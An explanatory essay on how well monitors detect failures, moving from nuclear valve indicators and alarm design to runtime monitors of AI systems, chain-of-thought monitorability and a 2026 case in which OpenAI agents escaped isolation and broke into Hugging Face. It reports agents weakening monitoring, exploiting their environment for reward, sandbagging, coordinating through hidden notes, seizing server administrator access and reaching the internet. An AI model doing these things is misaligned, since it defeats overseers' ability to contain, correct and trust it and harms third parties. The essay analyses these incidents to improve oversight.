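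Operators at another plant had already faced the same problem. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

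The accident also revealed that nobody had properly tested some of the protective equipment. Charcoal filters for trapping radioactive iodine worked less well than they were designed to, apparently because earlier misuse had exhausted part of their capacity. The NRC had waived the required test for the filters in one building and had never required a test for those in another.

### Measuring the effect

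A designer should measure the condition people need to know about, not the command meant to produce it. NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* describes a post-accident demand that every licensed plant show the positions of its relief and safety valves in the control room. Under the detailed guidance, a plant could measure either the valve's position directly or the flow in the pipe beyond it.

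Acoustic sensors can detect the flow through a relief valve. For *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, a study for EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, engineers fitted sensors to six types of valve, opened the valves under simulated plant conditions, and measured the background noise in two working plants. Depending on the type of valve, the acoustic level was 100 to 1,000 times greater when the valve was open than when it was shut. With such a large gap, a threshold can give very few false alarms or missed openings. EPRI notes that the sensors attach to the outside of the valve or to nearby pipes, so they don't depend on the control signal.

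Other measurements have different weaknesses. A switch on the valve's stem shows that the stem has moved, but a closed valve may still leak. A thermometer in the discharge pipe responds to leaks, but the pipe stays hot for a while after the valve shuts. The NRC's *Accident Monitoring Instrumentation* (1995), a licensing file for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, describes a reactor whose relief valves had stem switches, acoustic detectors and thermometers. A leak would also change the level, pressure and temperature in the tank that collected the discharge. These measurements are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

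The command is still worth displaying if the label is accurate. A light marked "close signal sent", next to one that shows the valve's position, would make a stuck valve obvious. An alarm could also sound whenever the two disagreed for more than a few seconds. Similarly, a software message that a backup has finished may mean only that a program has sent the files. The best way to find out whether the backup works is to restore some of the files.

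### Heartbeats

Designers can detect a dead monitor simply by having it send regular heartbeat messages to a separate receiver, which sounds an alarm when they stop. Suppose a monitor sends one every minute and the network loses 1% of them. If the receiver sounds an alarm after a single missing message, it will give about 14 false alarms a day. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, and losses are independent, it will give about one false alarm every two years and still detect a dead monitor within a few minutes.

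According to the proof-test formula, a monitor that fails once a year on average and is tested every month spends about 4% of the time broken without anyone knowing. A heartbeat signal makes that time negligible, as long as the signal stops when the monitor fails.

Heartbeats often continue after the work they are meant to confirm has stopped. At Azure, they kept arriving after customers had lost their connections, and a monitoring program can keep sending them after it has stopped receiving data. Designers can reduce this risk by having the code that performs the checks also send the heartbeat, and by including in each message how much the monitor has checked. A message reporting that the monitor examined 412 of the 600 sessions that started in the past hour shows that it is running and that it covered only 69% of them.

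The receiver should not share a power supply or network connection with the monitor, because one breakdown could then disable both. The monitored system also should not be able to change the monitor or the receiver. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

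### Planting known faults

A heartbeat doesn't show whether a monitor can detect a failure, so someone has to test that by simulating one. The grower could put her thermometer in a bucket of ice water and see whether the buzzer wakes her. This tests the sensor, the threshold, the battery and the buzzer, and whether she can hear it from her bed. The test button on a typical smoke alarm tests less, because it doesn't show whether smoke can get into the chamber.

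If a monitor catches all 20 planted failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on its miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such failures, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Even that result applies only to failures like the planted ones. Whoever chooses the planted failures will probably think of the same ones as the monitor's designers, so it is better to copy past failures that the monitor missed or ask outsiders to invent new ones.

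Planted failures can also test the people who respond. Airport security scanners sometimes add an image of a weapon to an ordinary bag to see whether the operator notices. Operators also see weapons more often this way than they would if only real ones appeared. In the worked example, only 9.5 of about 109 alarms were true. If a supervisor planted 50 more failures and the monitor caught nearly all of them, more than a third of alarms would be caused by a real or planted failure, which might keep reviewers from dismissing alarms out of habit.

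Staff who know when a test is due will be unusually attentive, and a real failure during a test may look like part of it. The organisation therefore needs to keep a record of what it planted, hidden from the people being tested, that someone else can check immediately if an alarm looks serious.

### Evidence that bypasses the monitor

People discover some failures without the monitor, through a customer's complaint, an unexpected bill or a row of dead plants. Designers can use these discoveries to estimate how many failures the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor caught 40 failures last year and customers reported 20, including 10 that the monitor had caught. If customers are equally likely to report failures whether or not the monitor caught them, the monitor catches about half of all failures. The 40 it caught then suggest a total of about 80. Since only 50 are known, the monitor and the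 customers probably both missed about 30.

This estimate is usually too low, because a conspicuous failure is easier for both the monitor and the customers to notice. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Customers also can't report a failure that looks like correct service, and they can report other failures only after those failures have reached them.

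### Auditing the cases without an alarm

A random audit can find failures that neither the monitor nor anyone else has noticed. Suppose a monitor raises no alarm in 1,000,000 sessions, and reviewers check 50,000 of them at random and find no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 50,000, so the million sessions could still include up to about 60 missed failures.

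Sixty missed failures in a million sessions could be a small or large share of all failures, depending on how many the monitor caught. If it caught 95 in the same period, its detection rate would be only 61%. A clean audit of 50,000 sessions is therefore consistent with a monitor that misses more than a third of failures. To rule out five or more missed failures with the same confidence, the reviewers would have to check about 450,000 sessions.

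The bound rises if reviewers overlook failures. If they recognise 80% of the failures they see, there could be about 75 missed failures after a clean audit instead of 60, and if they recognise half, there could be about 120. An organisation can estimate the share they recognise by including sessions with known failures in the audit without telling them which ones. It should also choose reviewers who don't rely on the same clues as the monitor, since those who do are likely to overlook the same failures.

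If an audit finds failures, designers can estimate the total as well as put an upper bound on it. Two failures among the 50,000 sessions would give an estimate of about 40 in the million, with an upper bound of about 126. Designers can also see what kind of failure the monitor missed in each case, which is often more useful than the estimate.

Reviewers can find more failures by concentrating on sessions that seem risky, such as those the monitor never examined or those that nearly triggered an alarm. But this weakens the evidence about the rest. Suppose that 100,000 of the million sessions seem risky and the reviewers spend half their time on them. If they found no missed failures, there could still be up to about 12 among the risky sessions and up to about 108 among the other 900,000. Some of the sample should always be random, because reviewers may overlook the same kinds of risky sessions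 that the monitor misses.

### Displaying "unknown"

Many displays have only two states, often a green light and a red one. If the light is green whenever there is no alarm, it stays green when the monitor stops working. Designers should add a third state, "unknown", and show "healthy" only when there is recent evidence for it.

Designers can give each result an expiry time. If a greenhouse monitor last received a believable temperature two minutes ago, the display can show "healthy". If no new reading arrives within, say, ten minutes, the display should change to "unknown" without waiting for a message from the monitor, which may no longer be able to send one. A summary of several monitors should follow the same rule and not show "healthy" when nine results are healthy and one is missing.

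A simpler alternative is to treat missing evidence as a fault. Some burglar alarms work this way and sound if anyone cuts the wire to a sensor. This makes sense when a false alarm does little harm, but it hides whether the problem is in the system or the sensor. If the display shows "faulty", the grower should look at the heater, and if it shows "unknown", she should start with the thermometer. Treating the two alike could also shut down a working system because of a broken sensor, as happened to Challenger's engine.

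The main objection to a third state, "unknown", is that people may learn to ignore it. If an organisation has 1,000 monitors and each is out of contact 0.1% of the time, an average of one will be "unknown" at any moment. Staff might also leave a monitor in that state because "unknown" sounds less serious than "faulty".

Nuclear plants deal with this by setting a deadline. At Beaver Valley, if a required measurement channel stopped working, operators had seven days to restore it, or 48 hours if fewer than the minimum number were left. If they missed the deadline, they had to shut the reactor down within another 12 hours. Rules for another reactor, also published by the NRC, allow it to keep running without its usual valve indicator as long as operators can infer the valve's position from other measurements, such as discharge temperature.

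Deadlines also make it harder to justify unnecessary monitors. In 1995, Beaver Valley's owner asked to remove some of the backup valve indicators from the list of required equipment. According to NRC's file, the owner argued that losing a backup indicator could force a shutdown while the main one still worked, and that shutdowns also carry risks. The list would still include one direct indicator for each valve, so the deadline would still apply if operators could no longer tell whether a valve was shut.

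## How accurate are runtime monitors of AI systems?

A greenhouse monitor can compare the temperature with a preset limit. Many AI systems are learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of explicit rules, and their monitors rarely have such a limit to check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often use learned models because they can't write a full specification. For example, nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a runway. A monitor therefore has to check something related to correctness, such as whether an image resembles the training images.

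A system's inputs can also drift away from its training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes drift as a common cause of declining accuracy. The correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers measure changes in its inputs or outputs instead. Drift also affects the monitor, because its designers set the threshold using older data.

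A runtime monitor is often a learned model itself. If it learned from examples similar to those used to train the model it monitors, or if it reads that model's internal calculations, one unusual input may mislead both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that redundant parts may share software, calibration or power supplies.

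In published tests, the performance of runtime monitors ranges from barely better than rejecting inputs at random to catching more than 90% of failures. The best results generally come from monitors built for the kind of failure being tested.

### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 more, which showed 79 runways. They counted an error if the model missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that didn't closely match the runway's true outline. This happened on 20.2% of the images.

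The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the engineers had designed for. The second measured four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected values that were rare in training. The third compared the model's internal values with those recorded when it had found runways correctly.

Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all images. The *safety gain* is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected, the *residual hazard* is the share that the model got wrong but the monitor accepted, and the *availability cost* is the share that the model got right but the monitor rejected. The last column gives the predictive value of a rejection, calculated from their figures.

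| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Conditions and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Conditions and internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
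| Image and internal | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting as many images at random would have caught about 41%. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other because their safety gains nearly add up, but the gains from random rejection would nearly add up too. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance by itself, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. These figures may understate the first monitor's usefulness, since engineers may want to reject images from outside the planned conditions even when the model is right.

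The researchers then corrupted the test images with blur, fog, excess brightness or random noise. Under the heaviest noise, the model made errors on 81.6% of images. The monitor of image properties caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image. The monitor of internal values flagged 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct results, so the images it flagged were much less likely to contain an error than the ones it accepted. It probably missed so many errors because it checks the values behind each box the model draws, and the model draws no box when noise keeps it from finding a runway.

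A moderate frosted-glass blur raised the model's error rate to 38.6%. The monitor of image properties caught only about one in six of those errors, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties it measured.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use. Waiting for several suspicious pictures before sounding an alarm might not help much, because fog that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next.

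### Missing pedestrians

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) report much better results for FAME, a system that turns written safety rules into runtime monitors. They used it to monitor a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 ordinary drives, the monitor gave no false alarms. In another 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these.

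That is a detection rate of 93.5%, but with only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. For the false-alarm rate, Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% per drive, slightly higher than the 3% given by the rule of three because they used a two-sided interval. At 3.6%, a car that made four such drives a day would give about one false alarm a week, which would be far too many if each one caused an emergency stop. The ordinary drives had clear visibility. A monitor is more likely to give a false alarm in fog where the detector still works, so the 69 difficult drives without a failure would have been a harder test.

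The definition of a failure is a bigger limitation than the sample size. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector didn't meet the same requirement the monitor checks. The test is therefore mainly evidence that the monitor applies its rule properly, and it provides less evidence about whether the rule covers what matters.

The two misses show why this is a problem. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule didn't apply because it covered only objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it stores the true identity of every object. A car on a real road would need another way to recognise pedestrians, so it would still face the oracle problem.

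### Would stopping the robot have helped?

Even an accurate alarm may come too late to prevent a failure, or trigger a response that wastes more than it saves. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two models that control a simulated robot arm. Each model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as where to put an object, and produces the arm's movements. An attempt failed if the arm hadn't finished the task within 220 steps.

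In a simulator, researchers can test what would have happened after a different response. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation and the model every eight or ten steps. They then restarted the attempt from a saved point several times, with small random disturbances, and let the model continue. They also restarted it with a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding, backed away and returned control to the model. They ran four restarts for each response at first, and 16 where the result was close. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

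They ran 128,340 restarts in total. To check whether restarting itself changed the outcome, they replayed 3,000 saved points under the original conditions, and the arm repeated its original movements exactly every time.

One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 66 of 481 attempts at tasks with altered conditions. Only 14 of these failures included a saved point from which continuing would probably have worked. The scripted recovery raised the number to 33, and neither response could have rescued 32 of the failures. For the other model, recovery did no better than continuing, and each could have rescued 25 of 55 failures. Recovery did worse in a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, where it could have rescued 41 of 87 failures, compared with 51 for continuing.

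Alarms often came too late for either response. In OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, the last recoverable point was typically step 44 if the model continued and step 64 with the scripted recovery. One simple monitor sounds an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while. In failed attempts, it sounded at step 133 on average, since it can only detect that the arm is stuck after some time. This delay is only part of the explanation, because the chance to recover usually ended early. Even alarms at random times would have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

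### When a false alarm wastes more than a true one saves

Stopping a hopeless attempt can still save time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a reset, which returns the robot to the start, as one unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a unit. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so a true alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent on the rest of the attempt. A false alarm unnecessarily adds a reset and a new attempt.

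Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate per successful attempt, *s* the average saving from a true alarm and *w* the average waste from a false one. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if *pds* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fw*, so the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

*f* = *pds* / ((1 − *p*)*w*)

For the simple monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, *p* is 13.7%, *d* is 88%, *s* is about 0.09 and *w* is about 1.24. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is therefore about 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, about 121 true alarms would save 11 units, while 63 false alarms would waste 78. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable rate would be only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the model and on when the false alarms occurred.

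Designers often aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%, which was already too high here. One monitor, based on an earlier design called SAFE, calculates a score from the robot model's internal values. The researchers chose a threshold that should have stopped 5% of successful attempts, judging by validation data. On new attempts in the simulator, the monitor stopped 26.5% of the successful ones.

The likely reason is that the new attempts involved tasks that were not in the earlier data. A successful attempt at an unfamiliar task may produce unusual internal values, which the monitor treats as a sign of failure. The simple monitor was tested on new attempts at familiar tasks, and its false-alarm rate rose only from the target of 5% to 7.25%.

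The usual measures of accuracy wouldn't have revealed these problems. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In these experiments, every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so just counting steps scored 1. The simple monitor scored 0.98 over whole attempts but only 0.64 when restricted to the early part of each attempt.

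Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five conventional measures of monitors' accuracy and timing with the monitors' effect on cost. The conventional measures favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost on earlier data, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response gave no alarms on new attempts.

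These results depend heavily on the assumption that a failure wastes only time. If the arm could break something or hurt somebody, a true alarm would save much more. Monitors are also more useful when failures are common. For weakened models that failed in at least a third of their attempts, the SAFE-style monitor reduced the total time lost in three of six tests. Responding to alarms with the gentler scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra time lost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this still didn't make the monitors clearly worthwhile for the stronger models.

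### Stopping a language model partway

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, so a monitor can stop it before it finishes. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple monitor of this kind. After each step, which may be a word, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output so far is safe or correct. The monitor sounds an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

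To set the threshold, the designer needs a collection of outputs already labelled as safe or unsafe. Suppose it contains 199 safe outputs. For each one, the designer notes the lowest score at any step, and then sets the threshold at the tenth lowest of these 199 scores. Nine of the safe outputs would have triggered the alarm. A new safe output is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking once it joins the others. It therefore has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of being among the lowest ten and causing a false alarm. In general, if a threshold gives *k* false alarms among *n* safe outputs, the method bounds the false-alarm rate at

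(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

This rate applies to each whole output, however many steps it has, so it already accounts for repeated checks. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, the method can't guarantee 5%, because even *k* = 0 gives a higher bound.

The guarantee holds on average over all the collections of safe outputs the designer might have drawn. With a collection of 199, the monitor's true false-alarm rate has about a one in ten chance of being above 7%. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that lets the designer limit the chance of exceeding the target, but it uses a lower threshold and so misses more failures.

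Both versions assume that future outputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the guarantee no longer applies. The jump from 5% to 26.5% in the SAFE-style robot monitor, which didn't use this method, shows how badly a threshold can perform on unfamiliar cases.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of error. Designers can instead apply the same calculation to labelled unsafe outputs to limit the share that the monitor misses, but they then have to accept whatever false-alarm rate results. In the experiments, a strict limit on misses led to many false alarms.

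Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematical problems, using a verifier trained to judge each step of a solution. One monitored model, Mistral-7B, solved only 26% of the problems. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of its wrong solutions, on average about halfway through the solution. A more complicated method caught more of them but raised the alarm later. When they replaced the verifier with Mistral's own confidence in the words it was writing, the monitor caught only about half of the wrong solutions, as we'd expect if a model is often confident in its mistakes.

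At those error rates, about 90% of the alarms for Mistral would be correct, mainly because Mistral was wrong so often. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model in the experiment, solved 90% of the problems, so only a quarter of the alarms for it would be correct at the same rates.

The results for harmful content depended on the verifier. On the FineHarm dataset, a verifier trained for that task caught nearly all harmful outputs. In conversations where testers tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitor used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. Calibration can limit false alarms with any verifier, but it can't make a weak verifier detect more harmful content.

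### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text and look for signs that the first is cheating or pursuing the wrong goal. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether this works. The paper uses *monitorability* to mean how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

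Some of the evaluations are experiments in which researchers give a model the same question many times, with and without an influence such as a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the wrong answer becomes more common with the hint, the monitor should be able to detect the hint's influence from the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes two other kinds of evaluation, which test whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a problem and whether it predicts a property of the final answer.

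OpenAI's metric, g-mean², is a monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases in which it raises no alarm. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores zero, and one that raises an alarm at random half the time scores 0.25.

A model would give some of its wrong answers even without a hint, so the detection rate needs a correction. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of the 50 percentage points, or 60% of the wrong answers given with it. A monitor that attributes 60% of these answers to the hint scores 100% for detection. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that whether a hint caused an answer is a counterfactual question, so a monitor might flag the right number of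 answers without identifying the ones the hint caused.

Some studies leave false alarms out of their scores. The score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses only the corrected detection rate, so a monitor that attributed every answer to the hint would get a perfect score. This score isn't comparable with scores that count false alarms, even though both are called monitorability.

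Even g-mean² doesn't indicate how useful a monitor will be in practice, because it leaves out the base rate. A monitor with a 99% detection rate and an 18% false-alarm rate and one with an 82% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate both score 0.81. If one case in 1,000 is bad, about 0.5% of the first monitor's alarms will be true, compared with about 8% of the second's.

Random variation can also make monitorability seem to fall. During the training of one OpenAI model, monitorability appeared to drop on a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on those questions, not that it was learning to hide its intentions. Many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, but the monitor's score was reduced when it didn't detect an intention to sandbag in them.

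The problem arose because the researchers ran each question only 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Even if a hint has no effect, about half of the questions will seem to show one by chance. Their new procedure uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint clearly had an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. Using the same runs for both would favour questions whose results were exaggerated by luck. Under the new procedure, too few questions from late in training qualified for a reliable score, so the apparent drop disappeared.

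In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it considered the decline real. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, as describing the decrease as "substantial" and reporting that it held for most output lengths.

A decline like this makes the absence of an alarm less informative. Suppose the detection rate fell from 90% to 70%, with a constant false-alarm rate of 10%. The absence of an alarm would then cut the odds of a problem to a third of their previous value, instead of a ninth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds, in a change log dated 9 September, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

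It is not yet clear what makes a model's reasoning easy to monitor. Models that can control how they write their reasoning could use that ability to hide something. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared this ability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of evaluation.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose assessing the text of a model's reasoning directly. Another model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well, but Emmons and colleagues warn that the method measures only default behaviour and can't replace tests with models that are trying to evade the monitor.

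### When the reasoning is wrong

A model's reasoning may be easy to read but still describe the world inaccurately. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied a driving model that writes a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light", and then plans the car's path. They collected 150 explanations and paths from a simulator and judged a third of the explanations unreliable. Most of these misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car in the next lane directly ahead.

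Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the model's planned path. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but even a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would have raised an alarm for 19 safe paths and missed two of the nine unsafe ones.

Yu and colleagues built automatic monitors to find the mismatches. The best design had an F₁ score between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model made the judgement. F₁ combines the detection rate with the predictive value and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. All four models did better when given the car's path relative to the road's lanes instead of raw coordinates, because in raw coordinates a car following a bend can look as if it is changing lanes. The researchers had removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which would not be possible while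 a car is driving.

### Classifiers in public use

AI companies use classifiers to block dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or computer attacks. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for its cyberattack classifiers, so they will still block some harmless requests. They give fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than the classifiers on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Users can't tell from this how often harmless requests will be blocked, since "fewer" could mean a fall from 5% to 4% or from 5% to 0.1%.

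A single overall rate could also be misleading. If 1% of harmless requests are about biology and a classifier blocks half of those and no other harmless requests, its false-alarm rate is only 0.5%, but biology students would find the system almost unusable. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the response to it. When Fable 5's biology classifier triggers, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A student whose harmless question triggers the classifier can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

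Other monitors check what the model itself does, and a figure from Anthropic helps to estimate the base rate for these. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. The figure is the share of outputs in which the monitoring caught an attempt, not an error rate, so the true share of attempts could be higher. If one output in 10,000 contains an attempt, a monitor that caught every attempt but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other outputs would still raise about ten false alarms for each true one.

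A classifier's detection rate is especially hard to establish when people are trying to defeat it. Attackers look for wording that the classifier misses and can reuse it once they find it, so the rate measured on past requests may be much higher than the rate on future ones. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. This is more reassuring the more skilled people have looked for one, and the longer they have looked.

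## What did the warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do this. They were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for the answers online. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions before the break-in when somebody at the company noticed agents doing something they shouldn't, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

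### Disallowed access in May, an alarm in June

The agents could download software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, but OpenAI did not allow many of them onto the internet. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on this server, and by 26 May some were using it to get online. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and instances of disallowed internet access.

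This showed that the isolation had failed, whatever the agents did online. The isolation was there to contain anything an agent might try, and a harmless first escape is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. The failure may have seemed harmless because one early note only asked other agents to upload a missing file. Someone could have searched the server's records for more outside requests and more notes, which went back to 12 May. The server stayed in service, and agents kept using it as a relay in June.

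Leaving the route open also affected the models. OpenAI was training them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and some agents earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings to complete them. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the intrusion. That model had trained while the notes and the internet route were available.

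On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm because something in the research environment was scanning the network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

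The alarm showed only that something was scanning the network. The responders correctly identified the source and, because the evaluation asked models to hack, presumably inferred that the agents were doing roughly what it required. But knowing which program caused an alarm doesn't show that the program stayed within its limits. Checking the server's list of administrators would have been a good test, because agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code on the server came later, on 29 June, so there was still time to prevent it.

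### An outage and a repair

The package server kept running for eight days under the agents' control. It went down late on 4 July because they were using it heavily. An alarm went off on 5 July, and responders found an administrator account and software that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the server offline the same day.

The loss of service led to the server's removal, which neither the disallowed internet access nor the network scan had done. An outage is hard to overlook because it stops the work of everyone who needs the server. If the agents had made fewer requests, the server might have stayed up and the compromise might have lasted longer. Continued operation is especially weak evidence against an intrusion, because an intruder using a system also needs it to keep working.

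OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it had found, withdrew a login that many agents shared and restricted the requests agents could make. These measures addressed the flaw that responders knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Responders had connected the message board with ExploitGym on 27 June, more than a week earlier, but the finding had not reached those leaders.

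OpenAI's timeline lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, all unsuccessful. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three failures would leave a 95% upper bound of 63% on that chance. Even this bound is too optimistic, because agents try different methods, so one failure reveals little about whether the next attempt will succeed. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the internet, and agents soon set up a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the server but was still running the same models, which had learned to look for such routes.

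A better test would have been to run a few tasks under close observation before resuming the rest. It should have started with the hardest, because agents that couldn't solve a task in the intended way were the most likely to look for another way. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there.

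### Two companies investigate

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice it at the time. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders traced this to ExploitGym too, but at first found nothing linking it to Hugging Face. Agents were still active in OpenAI's systems more than five hours after the alarm. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

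Each company held part of the evidence. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, comparing records that day might have revealed the connection three days earlier. The alarm on 19 July was lucky, because the agents' later activity inside OpenAI set it off, not the break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have had to learn of its agents' involvement from Hugging Face.

### How much was the June alarm worth?

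OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. But the responders on 27 June didn't yet know which alarms mattered, and the security tool may have raised many similar ones during evaluations that ask models to hack. If one in five such alarms came from agents that had taken over a server, letting the evaluation continue was reckless. If it was one in 5,000, stopping every time might have made the evaluations impossible to run. Without a count of the harmless alarms, nobody can calculate how likely such an alarm was to mean that an agent had taken over a server.

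The decision to continue is easier to judge than the alarm. When responders made it, they knew that agents were moving through the network via a shared server. Such movement is presumably much rarer and more worrying than a network scan, though how often it is harmless is also unknown. A pause of a few hours would have delayed one evaluation. Under the cost rule, even a small chance of a serious compromise would have justified pausing, or at least checking the server's accounts while the evaluation ran.

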